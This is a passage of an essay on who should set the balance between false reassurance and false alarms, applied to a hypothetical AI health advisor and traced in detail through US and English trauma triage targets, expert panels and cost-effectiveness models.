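*A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) raises the more practical worry that decisions may become skewed if scientists and policy makers both allow for the same consequences. Suppose a cautious developer doubles every probability that an advisor displays. A user who thinks a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a wasted trip will go to hospital when the display shows 10%. The real risk is then 5%, which is the right cutoff for someone who thinks a missed emergency is 19 times as bad,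 a ratio that neither the developer nor the user chose. This is a good reason to keep caution out of the probability and put it in the cutoff, where people can see it.

### "12% chance this is an emergency"

Suppose a developer follows Jeffrey and builds a system that tells the breathless person at two in the morning only that "there is a 12% chance that this is an emergency." The answer includes no judgement about how bad false reassurance is compared with a false alarm, and a user who knows their own cutoff can apply it to the 12%.

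Most users would lose a good deal if they were given only a probability. Jeffrey's doctor and vet already knew what polio does and what it would mean to go without the vaccine, but the breathless person may not know how fast a clot can kill, or whether a hospital could do anything tonight that a GP couldn't do tomorrow. The right action depends on that information, which the probability doesn't contain. In the earlier example with invented harms, a 12% chance of danger justified a hospital visit only if the person could not see a GP the next day.

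The choice of cutoff now falls to the user, who may not realise they are making one. Someone who reasons that 12% means "probably fine" and goes back to bed is using a cutoff of 50%, which treats a missed emergency as no worse than a wasted trip. Few people would defend weighting the two equally if they saw it written down. Someone too ill or frightened to decide will probably stay where they are, which, if they are in danger, has the same result as advice to wait.

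The developer also keeps much of the influence that giving a number was meant to pass to the reader, because it still chooses how to present the number. "There is an 88% chance that this can wait" gives the same estimate as a 12% chance that it can't, but sounds like reassurance. A 12% risk looks low next to the 16.6% of breathless Dutch callers who had a life-threatening condition, and alarming next to the risk for a healthy person on an ordinary night. If the reply begins with chest colds and mentions clots in its last line, some readers will stop before they reach the clots. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion partly on the ground that scientists have to put their results in some particular form for the people they advise. The developer of an AI advisor has to do the same with its estimates.

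A system that gives only probabilities still needs a cutoff for what to mention. Almost any symptom has a tiny chance of being caused by something terrible, and a reply that listed every such cause would be useless. If the system mentions a heart attack at 2% but not at 0.2%, its developer has decided which risks people may ignore. Leaving out the heart attack reassures even a user who would never have thought of it.

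The system could also explain the consequences, give a range such as 6% to 20%, and help the user work out a cutoff. That would be much better than giving the bare number, but the system would still choose which harms to raise and how to describe them to a person who may be breathless and short of time. Jeffrey himself allowed for an alternative in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. An AI advisor could do that by asking about the user's circumstances before making a recommendation. In both designs, somebody's judgement about harm affects what the user is likely to do, so the question of who may make that judgement remains.

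### Knowing the facts and having authority over the values

Rudner's argument, if it works, shows that experts make value judgements, but not that they are entitled to make them. Rudner hoped that a "science of ethics" would eventually establish which value decisions people ought to make, and expected it to take many generations even to get properly started.

Setting a cutoff requires factual estimates and a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. An emergency doctor may know better than anyone how often people with these symptoms have clots, how much a six-hour delay adds to the risk of death and how long patients with minor complaints wait to be seen. Other people can check those claims and correct them with better data. But the doctor might say that preventing one missed clot is worth 50 wasted nights in a waiting room, while a patient who agrees on every fact says it is worth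 20. Medical training gives the doctor no obvious authority over the patient on that point.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because a phrase like "serious harm" involves both. Knowledge also matters to authority, because people can't choose a ratio that reflects what they care about unless they know what a delay can do.

Two public decisions about health care illustrate the risks of involving the public without enough expertise, and of relying on experts without the public. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (Hutton Ferris and Kniess, 2026) describes a public consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s on which procedures Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, should cover. The citizens ranked vasectomies above hip replacements, which Hutton Ferris and Kniess consider a bad decision caused by a lack of expertise. In Ontario, panels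 of experts and other interested parties made the decisions in a programme to cut waiting times, and the public was not involved. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found that nobody could tell whether the experts had identified or applied the relevant reasons as the public would have.

Karaca advises developers to use the values of a model's intended users. In his main example, a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and the intended user is the bank. The developer balances the bank's willingness to take risks against its wish for security, and the applicant who is wrongly refused has no say. With a health advisor, the "user" could be the hospital that pays for it or the patient who types the question. A crowded hospital may want fewer false alarms than its patients would.

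### Accountability for reasonableness

If people disagree about the values and no expert can settle the disagreement, they may still agree on a fair way of deciding. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed one, which they called accountability for reasonableness, in a 1997 article on how health insurers should limit what they cover. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* uses the framework to examine recommendations for intensive care, and explains that it is needed because agreement on which principles should come first is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to reach. The British National Health Service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used the framework as a guide.

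It has four conditions, and each of them could apply to an advisor's cutoff:

| Condition | General requirement | For an advisor's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them. | The operator publishes the cutoff, the cost ratio behind it and the reasons for both. |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people could accept those reasons as relevant. | The harm of delay and the crowding of hospitals qualify. Keeping users on the app for longer does not. |
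| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it. | A patients' group can bring evidence that false alarms cost rural users a day's wages. |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions. | A body outside the company can demand the records. |

The framework doesn't specify who should decide. Hutton Ferris and Kniess point out that public participation is not an integral part of it. Daniels thought members of the public could help by raising more reasons and making the process more visible, but that they could not speak for wider groups that hadn't elected them and couldn't recall them. A private company could therefore meet all four conditions, as Daniels and Sabin originally hoped insurers would.

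Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, makes the serious criticism that the relevance condition lets in many considerations but gives no way of weighing them once everyone has given their reasons. His example is NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England must fund. Besides cost-effectiveness, NICE may consider how severe a disease is, how innovative the treatment is, and whether the patients are children or near the end of life, among other things. When these conflict, its committee members have to rely on intuitions they can't fully explain to anyone else. Custom and vested interests can then decide the outcome unnoticed, and drug companies lobby hard to influence it.

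The same could easily happen with a cutoff. A developer could announce that it had considered missed emergencies, crowded hospitals and needless worry, and had settled on 5%. Each reason is relevant, but none explains why the figure isn't 1%, which would give missed emergencies about five times as much weight relative to false alarms.

Daniels answers the general complaint by saying that no available principle is precise enough to settle how to weigh the considerations, which is why a fair process is needed. For a cutoff between two kinds of advice, though, the decision-maker can do better than NICE's list, because the weighing ends in a single ratio. The developer could publish that ratio, the alternatives it rejected, and how many errors of each kind every alternative would have produced. That wouldn't prove the ratio right, but it would give outsiders a much better chance of finding out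 if the real reason for choosing 5% was that other companies use it.

### Tests for anyone who would set the cutoff

These arguments suggest five tests for any person or body that proposes to choose the balance between the two errors.

1. **Knows the consequences.** The candidate can estimate how many false reassurances and false alarms a cutoff will produce among the people who actually use the advisor, and what happens to those people afterwards.
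2. **Bears the consequences or answers for them.** It matters whether this covers both errors. A company that faces lawsuits over missed emergencies but pays nothing for wasted trips has a reason to set the cutoff too low, and an overcrowded hospital may have a reason to set it too high.
3. **Gives public reasons.** These include the cost ratio itself, since a list of considerations can support almost any cutoff.
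4. **Can be challenged.** People whom the cutoff harms can object to someone with the power to make the candidate respond.
5. **Can revise the choice.** The candidate finds out when the error rates or the users change, and is able to alter the cutoff.

A candidate who fails the first test can get help, since doctors and statisticians can explain the consequences to a patient or a judge. Failing the second is harder to fix, because making someone answer for harm to other people usually takes a contract or a law. The third and fourth tests apply mainly to those who choose on behalf of others. An adult who decides to risk a night at home owes the public no explanation, unless the decision affects someone else, such as a child in their care.

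## The trauma triage targets and the panels that set them

American trauma surgeons publish limits for both kinds of error, and the panels that write the rules for ambulance crews publish their membership and much of their reasoning. These records show how one profession chose a balance.

An ambulance crew with an injured patient has to choose between the nearest hospital and a trauma centre, which has the staff and equipment to treat severe injuries at once but may be much farther away. States grade trauma centres by level, and Level I centres have the most resources. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) cites a national study in which severely injured adults had 25% lower mortality at Level I centres than at hospitals that weren't trauma centres. The benefit for older adults is less certain. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured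 Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues) reports that some studies find lower mortality among them and others find no difference.

Crews don't estimate a probability of severe injury. They use a checklist called the field triage guideline, which in 2011 had four steps:

1. Vital signs and consciousness, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90.
2. Visible injuries, such as a crushed limb or a stab wound to the chest.
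3. How the injury happened, such as an adult's fall of more than 20 feet.
4. Special considerations, such as pregnancy or the use of blood thinners.

A patient who meets any criterion in steps 1 to 3 should go to a trauma centre. A patient who meets only a step 4 criterion should go to a trauma centre or to another hospital that can evaluate them quickly. Adding a criterion has much the same effect as lowering a cutoff, because it sends more patients to trauma centres, both those who need one and those who don't.

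The American College of Surgeons, a professional association, has published versions of this checklist in its trauma care manual since 1986. The manual also gives acceptable rates of undertriage (here, taking a severely injured patient to a hospital that isn't a trauma centre) and overtriage (taking someone with lesser injuries to a trauma centre).

### Where the 5% came from

Published accounts of the College's targets differ. Barraco, Chiu and colleagues (2010), in *Triage of the Trauma Patient*, write that the College based its checklist on 5–10% undertriage and 30–50% overtriage. Braken, Amsler and Gross (2018), in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU*, attribute the same figures to the manual's 2006 edition and say that the College tightened both in 2014. However, *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*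 and *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) both give the 2006 targets as 5% undertriage and 25–50% overtriage.

The 2006 edition's wording supports 5% and 25–50%. The looser pair probably comes from an earlier edition, because Barraco and colleagues searched only literature published up to 2005.

| Version | Undertriage | Overtriage |
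|---|---|---|
| Probably before 2006 | 5–10% | 30–50% |
| 2006 manual | Up to 5% | 25–50% |
| 2014 manual | Up to 5% | 25–35% |
| 2021 guideline | At most 5% | At most 35% |

In 2014 the College changed only the upper end of the overtriage range. A lower end makes sense because a service that sends hardly anyone to a trauma centre unnecessarily is probably missing severe injuries.

Neither the 2006 manual nor the later papers that apply the 5% target show how it was derived. The manual supports its overtriage range by saying that "most agree" on it. Davis and colleagues found no studies that validated the ranges in the 2006 or 2014 editions.

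The College did explain why it wanted undertriage to be rarer than overtriage. Undertriage can lead to preventable deaths, whereas the College held that overtriage does the patient little or no harm and mainly costs money and burdens trauma centres. It made an exception for disasters, when patients with minor injuries can take up care that others need to survive. This reasoning supports a lower limit for undertriage than for overtriage, but it doesn't justify choosing 5% over 2% or 10%.

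### Which patients and which percentage

The 5% limit applies to patients with an Injury Severity Score above 15. Doctors calculate the score by grading the injuries in each region of the body, squaring the grades of the three worst regions and adding the squares. A single grade 4 injury therefore counts as severe, because 4² is 16. In the research that Davis and colleagues cite, a score of 16 corresponded to a 10% risk of death.

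Doctors can calculate the score only once they have found all the injuries, usually after the patient has left hospital. It also measures how badly someone is hurt, which is not quite the same as whether they need a trauma centre. Davis and colleagues describe a 1990 review of 814 trauma patients. Of those who needed an operation, fluids or invasive monitoring, 28% had scores below 15, and 17% of the patients with scores of 14 or more needed none of these.

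The 2006 manual offers a second way to count undertriage, with a stricter limit of 1%. It counts patients who went to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre and then died of potentially preventable causes. The manual's example for overtriage uses a different definition again. It treats a trip to a trauma centre as justified if the patient died, stayed in hospital for more than 48 hours, or needed intensive care or an operation. Many patients with scores of 15 or less would meet at least one of these criteria. A service could therefore count the same patient as not undertriaged if they went to a local hospital and not overtriaged if they went to a trauma centre.

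The choice of denominator matters even more. In 2014 the College introduced a simple method for checking whether hospitals call out the full trauma team for the right patients. It is known as the Cribari matrix, and its formulas are:

undertriage = severely injured patients without the full team / all patients without the full team

overtriage = other patients with the full team / all patients with the full team

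The matrix therefore measures the share of reassurances that are false and the share of alarms that are false. Newgard and colleagues instead define undertriage as 1 minus sensitivity and overtriage as 1 minus specificity.

An invented example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose crews see 20,000 injured patients, 3.1% of them severely injured, and use a checklist with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Under the 2021 definitions, the checklist would just meet both limits.

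| | Severely injured | Not severely injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken to a trauma centre | 589 | 6,783 | 7,372 |
| Taken elsewhere | 31 | 12,597 | 12,628 |
| Total | 620 | 19,380 | 20,000 |

Of the patients crews take to a trauma centre, 92% are not severely injured. The next table compares the two ways of counting for this service, for a service that takes nobody to a trauma centre, and for the hospital in Fresno, California, that Davis and colleagues studied. The Fresno figures cover whether the hospital called its full trauma team, rather than where crews took the patient.

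| | Undertriage, 2021 definition | Undertriage, matrix | Overtriage, 2021 definition | Overtriage, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented service | 5% | 0.2% | 35% | 92% |
| Taking nobody to a trauma centre | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | Undefined |
| Fresno hospital | 55% | 24% | 18% | 45% |

Where severe injury is rare, the matrix's formula is misleading, because a service that took nobody to a trauma centre would meet the 5% limit. Severe injury was rare at the Swedish hospitals in Linder and colleagues' study, so their undertriage was only 4.8% by this formula, against 53.8% by the other. The College designed the matrix for hospitals where severe injuries are more common. Almost a third of the Fresno patients were severely injured, so never calling the full team would have given 32% undertriage.

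The overtriage limit has the opposite problem. The 2006 manual calculates overtriage as a share of the patients taken to trauma centres, while Newgard and colleagues quote the 35% limit with a definition based on the share of patients with lesser injuries. If unnecessary trips could make up at most 35% of all trips to trauma centres, the invented service could make only 317 of them while still catching 589 severe injuries. Under the newer definition it could make 6,783, more than twenty times as many, even though the limit looks almost the same.

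Researchers have nevertheless treated the two limits as a ready-made specification. In *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) used them to choose cutoffs for a score meant to identify injured children at risk of dying. Their data covered 333,995 Korean children, of whom 240 died in hospital. The researchers used the false-negative and false-positive rates rather than the matrix, because the matrix understates undertriage when most injuries are minor. They then looked for the cutoffs that exceeded the two limits by the fewest percentage points in total.

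The cutoffs they recommend gave 9.2% undertriage and 30.9% overtriage, missing about 22 of the children who died and flagging about 103,000 who survived. Their method gives one percentage point above either limit the same weight, although a point of undertriage is two or three children who died and a point of overtriage is about 3,300 who lived. In effect, it treats missing one child who died as equal to flagging roughly 1,400 who survived. That ratio comes from how rare death was in the data, not from anyone's view of the harms.

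### The 2011 panel

How well triage meets the College's targets depends largely on the criteria on the checklist. In 2005 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, worked with the College to convene a National Expert Panel on Field Triage to revise the criteria. CDC reconvened the panel in 2011.

The membership list for December 2011 has 37 names. Most are surgeons, emergency physicians, ambulance officials and researchers, and the others include nurses and federal officials. One member worked for ATX Group/Cross Country Automotive, a car-industry company. The checklist includes crash data transmitted by vehicles, so the industry had useful knowledge to offer and possibly a commercial interest. No member is listed as a patient or a member of the public.

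Four CDC researchers screened 2,052 articles and selected 241, and a working group added 48 more. The panel met in April to discuss the articles. For criteria about how an injury happened, the panel used a positive predictive value of 20% as the threshold for discussion, meaning that at least one in five patients who met a criterion had to be severely injured. Members relied on their expert opinion where good research was lacking, and they did not have to reach consensus on any recommendation.

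The 20% threshold was a value judgement, although the panel presented it as part of its method. By the formula F/(F + M), taking patients with a 20% risk of severe injury to a trauma centre is worthwhile if missing a severe injury is at least 4 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Someone who thought a miss was 10 times as bad would also want to include a criterion with a predictive value of 10%. The threshold decided only which criteria the panel would discuss, but a criterion it never discussed had little chance of getting onto the checklist.

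The panel recorded another judgement in a footnote to the checklist. A breathing rate above 29 a minute counted as a danger sign in infants as well as adults, and the panel kept this limit "to maintain a higher level of overtriage for infants". It was accepting more false alarms for babies than for other patients. Many people would agree with that, but the panel didn't explain in the footnote how many more were acceptable, or why.

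Sasser and colleagues also give an estimate of how many severe injuries would be missed under the previous revision, made in 2006. Researchers applied the revised checklist to 11,892 patients at three Level I centres. It would have identified 1,423 fewer patients for transport to a trauma centre, but 78 patients would have been undertriaged, meaning that their severe injuries were missed. The 78 seem to be among the 1,423, so the revision would have avoided 1,345 unnecessary trips, or about 17 for each severe injury missed. People should therefore prefer the revised checklist only if they think a missed severe injury is less than about 17 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. A separate analysis estimated that full adoption would save $568 million a year.

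Braken and colleagues calculated a similar trade-off for a single criterion. Their Swiss hospital used a German checklist to decide when to call out its trauma team, and one criterion covered occupants of cars and trucks in serious crashes. Dropping it would have prevented 257 false alarms and missed 8 more severe injuries, or about 32 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Undertriage under the checklist would have risen from 4.6% to 7.1%, above the College's limit. They considered this a minimal drawback given the improvement.

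How much dropping the criterion reduces overtriage depends on the denominator. Braken and colleagues report overtriage of 76% at their hospital and 62% without the criterion, but the 76% is a share of patients who got the trauma team and the 62% is a share of patients without severe injuries. As a share of all alarms, the checklist's overtriage would have fallen from 75% to 68%.

### The 2021 panel

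The College ran the next revision itself, with federal funding. The panel had 27 members, 11 of whom were also on the 2011 list. Ten members formed the steering committee, and most of the others represented professional organisations or had worked on earlier guidelines. The panel no longer had a car-industry seat, and the list again identifies no patient or public member.

The steering committee commissioned systematic reviews in advance. The panel met for two days in April 2021, and the committee drafted changes and gathered more data to answer members' questions. At a second meeting two months later the panel reached consensus on its recommendations. The committee then sent the draft to professional bodies, revised it, returned it to the panel, and repeated the cycle until it had dealt with every comment.

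Before the meetings, the College had also sent a 40-question survey through 29 national organisations, and 3,958 ambulance clinicians replied. Many found the four-step checklist too complicated to use at the scene, so the panel replaced it with two groups of criteria, for high and moderate risk. Crews now only had to check whether the patient could follow commands, instead of adding up a 15-point coma score. In studies that compared the two measures directly, the simpler one was nearly as accurate.

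The panel also abandoned the 20% threshold, because predictive values change with prevalence, which makes comparisons between studies unfair. It used likelihood ratios and the area under the ROC curve instead. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign is among severely injured patients than among others. Systolic blood pressure below 90, for example, occurs in 19% of severely injured patients and 5% of the rest, which gives a ratio of 3.8. If 10% of all patients are severely injured, 30% of those with low blood pressure will be, which is above the 20% threshold. If only 3.1% of all patients are severely injured, that share falls to 11%.

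The new measure is better for comparing evidence, but the panel still had to decide how strong a sign must be to justify a trip to a trauma centre. If 10% of patients are severely injured, low blood pressure justifies the trip when missing a severe injury is at least 2.4 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. If only 3.1% are, missing one has to be at least 8 times as bad.

The panel made such judgements case by case, one criterion at a time. A blood pressure below 90 catches only 4–5% of severely injured older adults, so the panel kept a higher threshold of 110 for them, which catches 13–29%. A higher threshold would also have caught somewhat more severe injuries in younger adults, but the panel kept 90 for them to avoid more false alarms. Falls from standing height are very common among older people, and the panel worried that counting them all would send too many older people to trauma centres.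 It therefore moved these falls to the list of factors that crews weigh using their own judgement, and counted them only when the patient had hit their head hard. The panel published a reason for each decision, but the reason is often what it "felt", and none of the reasons includes how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one severe injury.

### Practice, and whether 5% saves lives

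Services miss far more severe injuries than the target allows, and the College considers this error worse than unnecessary trips. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. Overtriage was therefore within its 35% limit, but undertriage was about three to seven times its 5% limit. Studies of children have found undertriage as high as 51%, and half of all seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. The panel made reducing undertriage an important goal of the revision.

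Existing trauma centres may not have room for all these patients. Davis and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania study suggesting that the state's trauma centres would need five times their current capacity to meet the 5% limit. In a national simulation, the necessary increase was 51%. If either figure is right, setting the target is partly a decision about how many trauma centres to pay for, which neither an ambulance crew nor a checklist can settle.

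It is hard to establish whether meeting the limit would save lives. Studies that compare trauma centres with other hospitals, including the one that found 25% lower mortality, suggest that missing a severely injured patient can be fatal. In an Ontario study of 11,398 severely injured adults, the odds of death were 24% higher for those who first went to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. But these results concern individual patients, and a service could still do more good by finding the few who need surgery within the hour than by bringing its overall rate of missed patients below 5%.

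Two studies of hospital trauma teams appear to conflict. *Precision of field triage* reports on 2,221 severely injured patients at a Norwegian hospital. Of those who did not get the trauma team, 19% died within 30 days, compared with 16% of those who did, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for injury severity, patients without the team had 2.3 times the odds of death. But 34% of them were over 70, compared with 7% of the others, and the adjustment did not include age, so age rather than the missing team may explain some of the extra deaths.

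In Fresno, the patients whom the matrix counted as undertriaged did much better than the rest. Among severely injured patients, 4.5% of those without the full team died, compared with 32% of those who had it. The full team almost certainly didn't cause the extra deaths, because the hospital followed the College's criteria in 99% of cases and so called the team for the patients in the worst condition. Their median coma score was 6 out of 15, compared with a normal 15 for those without the full team. Reviewers judged only 3 of the 14 delayed abdominal operations among patients without the full team to be unjustified. Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals should check for delays in treatment rather than rely on the matrix.

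Their results are from one hospital, which had surgeons and operating theatres on site and could call more staff if a patient got worse. The results are good evidence that such a hospital can provide good care with 24% undertriage by the matrix, but not that a severely injured patient can safely go to a hospital without those resources.

Comparing death rates at hospitals above and below the 5% limit would not settle the matter by itself. Older people who fall are easier to miss and more likely to die, so a hospital that treats many of them may exceed the limit and have a high death rate for reasons unrelated to its triage. A hospital can also get below 5% on the matrix because few of its patients are severely injured.

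### The panels as judges of value

The panels were good at assembling facts and correcting mistakes. Outsiders can read the reason for each criterion and dispute it, and later panels revised the criteria when the evidence changed. The 2006 panel had dropped a criterion for patients who took a long time to free from a vehicle. The 2021 panel restored it without a minimum time, after a review found that even short extrications predicted severe injury. Ambulance clinicians, who know best which rules a crew can apply at the roadside, had real influence on the wording.

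The panels left much less on record about values. Neither appears to have stated how many unnecessary trips are worth making to avoid one missed severe injury, and their decisions imply quite different answers. The 20% threshold for discussion fits a ratio of 4 unnecessary trips to one missed injury, while the 2006 revision makes sense only at a ratio below about 17. For the invented service with 3.1% prevalence, if its ROC curve has the standard bell-curve form, operating exactly at 5% undertriage and 35% overtriage would be the best choice only at a ratio of about 110, which is high enough to justify rejecting the 2006 revision.

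These figures come from different patients and rest on different assumptions, so they don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. A panel member could reasonably say that the 5% was an aspiration and the checklist was a compromise with what trauma centres could handle. But if the panels had published a ratio, somebody would have had to say so, and outsiders could then have asked whether the compromise was a good one.

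The targets are also weakly enforced. The 2014 manual requires trauma centres to review their undertriage and overtriage every quarter, and a centre that doesn't do so can receive a formal deficiency, but centres don't have to meet the limit. States are free to ignore the checklist. After the 2006 revision, 17% of states adopted it in full, while 61% used an older version or a different protocol. Local adaptation was deliberate, since distances and hospitals vary so much, and in 2011 the panel advised against calling the guidelines a "national protocol" for fear of discouraging it. The balance a patient gets may therefore depend on a state or local official whose reasons are less public than the panel's.

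Surgeons and ambulance clinicians bear some of the consequences, because they treat the patients whom triage missed and staff the centres that it fills. Patients bear others, which the College leaves out in its view that overtriage does them little or no harm. Their families must travel to a distant hospital and, in the United States, there is often a bill. A patient on the panel could have said whether they would accept being one of 17 people taken past their local hospital so that crews miss one fewer severe injury, even if they could not have said whether a blood pressure of 110 predicts internal bleeding in a 70-year-old. Neither panel's account of its methods mentions asking patients about this trade-off.

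## Targets set by economic models, surveys of doctors and national rules

The American panels never published how many unnecessary trips they would accept to avoid one missed severe injury. An economic model needs such a figure, or an equivalent, to produce an answer. English researchers built such a model for trauma triage, and its answer shaped a checklist that two English ambulance services later adopted.

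### The English economic model

England introduced major trauma centres in 2012, so its ambulance crews face the same choice between hospitals as American crews. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) asked in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* which balance between the two errors would give the health service the best value for money.

They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a score for quality of life, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to death. Ten years at a score of 0.7 therefore make 7 QALYs. The scores for injured people came from 154 patients who had filled in a questionnaire a year after their injury. The model works as follows:

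1. It creates 25,000 simulated patients who resemble 4,720 Dutch ambulance patients. About 9% are severely injured, with an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more.
2. It applies nine triage tools, whose sensitivities and specificities come from a study in the western United States.
3. It transfers some patients afterwards, including about a third of the severely injured people whom the tool missed.
4. It estimates who survives. A severely injured patient who stays at a local hospital has a 25% higher risk of dying within 30 days.
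5. It adds up each patient's lifetime health costs and QALYs, counting future ones for less.
6. It repeats the calculation 2,000 times with different plausible inputs, and averages the results.

The researchers then ranked the tools by the QALYs they produced and, for each step up the ranking, divided the extra cost by the extra QALYs. The best tool is the most effective one whose extra cost per extra QALY is no more than the health service will pay. The researchers excluded three of the nine tools because a mixture of two others could produce as many QALYs for less money.

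| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients per 100,000 who reach a trauma centre | Cost of each QALY gained over the tool above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 88.6% | 18,448 | – |
| 57.0% | 80.0% | 27,670 | £25,039 |
| 64.2% | 76.1% | 31,505 | £27,311 |
| 87.5% | 62.8% | 44,499 | £27,624 |
| 90.4% | 58.4% | 48,516 | £35,791 |
| 99.8% | 2.5% | 97,810 | £77,477 |

If the health service will pay £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the best tool finds 28.4% of severe injuries. At £30,000, the best tool finds 87.5%. The whole increase occurs between £25,000 and £28,000.

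The answer is so unstable because the tools differ little in value for money. Compared with the 28.4% tool, the 87.5% tool costs £339 more per patient and adds 0.013 QALYs, or about five days of full health. Among 100,000 patients, it prevents about 130 deaths in hospital but sends about 22,500 more people without severe injuries to a trauma centre, or roughly 170 for each death prevented.

The financial cost of overtriage in the model comes mostly from payments set by officials. The health service pays a trauma centre an extra £1,466 for a patient with moderate injuries (a score of 9 to 15) and £2,819 for one with severe injuries, but nothing extra for minor injuries. When Pollard and colleagues cut both payments to a quarter, the best tool at £20,000 per QALY changed from one with 28.4% sensitivity to one with 90.4%. An official who revised the payment scale could therefore change the "optimal"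 error rate even if medicine and people's views of the harms stayed the same.

The result also depends on whether patients with moderate injuries benefit from trauma centres, which nobody has established. The main analysis assumes that they don't. If they get even a quarter of the benefit that severely injured patients get, the best tool at £30,000 is the one that sends almost everyone to a trauma centre.

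The model also assumes that a missed patient who later moves to a trauma centre does as well as one who went there directly, which probably understates the harm of a miss. But its simulated patients average 47 years old, and later English data suggest that injured ambulance patients are much older and less often severely injured. Both differences would tend to make each QALY gained from a more sensitive tool cost more than the model estimates. The model is good evidence that 95% sensitivity is expensive with existing tools, but weak evidence for any particular lower figure.

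### What a higher spending limit would change

The model's answer depends on the limit on spending per QALY, which is a value judgement. In 2004, NICE adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 for its decisions on treatments. According to a UK government impact assessment, the range reflected its committees' earlier decisions and was a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. Committees need particular reasons to go above £20,000, such as a treatment being innovative.

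In late 2025 the government decided to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000, and the rise took effect in 2026. It applies only to technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines, and not to guidelines, which include NICE's advice on trauma services. NICE proposed extending the rise to all its guidance, but was still waiting for the government's decision when the new limits came into force.

Extending the rise to trauma triage would not change the preferred tool at either end of the range. At £25,000 it would still be the tool that detects 28.4% of severe injuries, by a margin of £39 per QALY, and at £35,000 it would still be the one that detects 87.5%, by £791. The rise would make a large difference in the middle of the range. For medicines already under evaluation, NICE planned to add £5,000 to the limit the committee had chosen. A committee that did the same for triage and moved from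 £23,000 to £28,000 would switch from the tool that misses 72% of severe injuries to the one that misses 12.5%.

Ministers now have the power to set the limit for these appraisals. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) justifies this by calling the limit "a matter of public policy" for an elected government. The same change removed NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a minister's direction. Of the 203 people and organisations who responded, 76% had opposed removing this duty. According to NICE's announcement, one aim of the higher limits is to support the life sciences sector. If the government extended them to trauma care, a decision made partly to support the drug industry could affect how many severe injuries ambulance crews are supposed to find.

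### Exchange rates between real tools

*Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) set out to give English ambulance crews one national checklist to replace the different ones each service used. It tested 22 tools on the records of 2,607 patients from four regions. Of these patients, 928 had injuries that would benefit from fast treatment at a trauma centre, under a definition agreed by a panel of clinicians.

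The researchers included every severe case they could match to an ambulance record, but only a random sample of the other patients. As a result, severe cases make up 36% of the data but 3.1% of the injured patients crews see. Most of those patients had fallen from standing height, and half were 75 or older.

Four tools performed best, because no other tool or mixture of tools found as many severe cases with as few false alarms. One was an older measure called the Trauma Score, and the other three were checklists the project had developed, a "specific", a "balanced" and a "sensitive" one. The next table applies their results to 1,000 injured people, of whom 31 are severe cases.

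| | Severe cases found | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra severe case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 3 | 28 | 8 | 3 |
| Specific tool | 12 | 19 | 47 | 5 |
| Balanced tool | 18 | 13 | 126 | 12 |
| Sensitive tool | 22 | 9 | 235 | 24 |
| Trauma centre for everyone | 31 | 0 | 969 | 86 |

The last column shows how many false alarms are added for each extra severe case found, compared with the row above and calculated from unrounded figures. Replacing the specific tool with the balanced one finds about 6 more severe cases and adds about 80 false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. This is worthwhile only to someone who thinks missing a severe case is more than 12 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Replacing the balanced tool with the sensitive one adds 24 false alarms for each extra case.

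A service's choice of tool therefore reveals a range for its cost ratio, provided that it knew these figures and based its choice on them. The specific tool suits a ratio between about 5 and 12, the balanced tool one between 12 and 24, and the sensitive tool one between 24 and 86. Fuller and colleagues put the range for the specific tool at 6 to 16, which the same arithmetic gives if 2.4% of patients are severe cases instead of 3.1%. A small uncertainty about prevalence therefore changes the range that a choice implies.

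None of the 22 tools comes near the American targets of 95% sensitivity and at least 65% specificity. A service could reach 95% sensitivity by using the sensitive tool and also sending a random 82% of the patients it cleared to a trauma centre. But 86% of the people without severe injuries would then go there too.

### How the experts chose

The project's experts settled on high specificity before they had these results. Fuller, Howes and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool*. It began with a survey of trauma specialists about which signs belonged on the checklist. The survey ran in several rounds, and participants saw the group's earlier answers before replying again. In the second round, 91% of respondents rejected patient preference as a criterion. That may be reasonable for a checklist meant to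 detect severe injury, but it left patients' wishes out of the tool.

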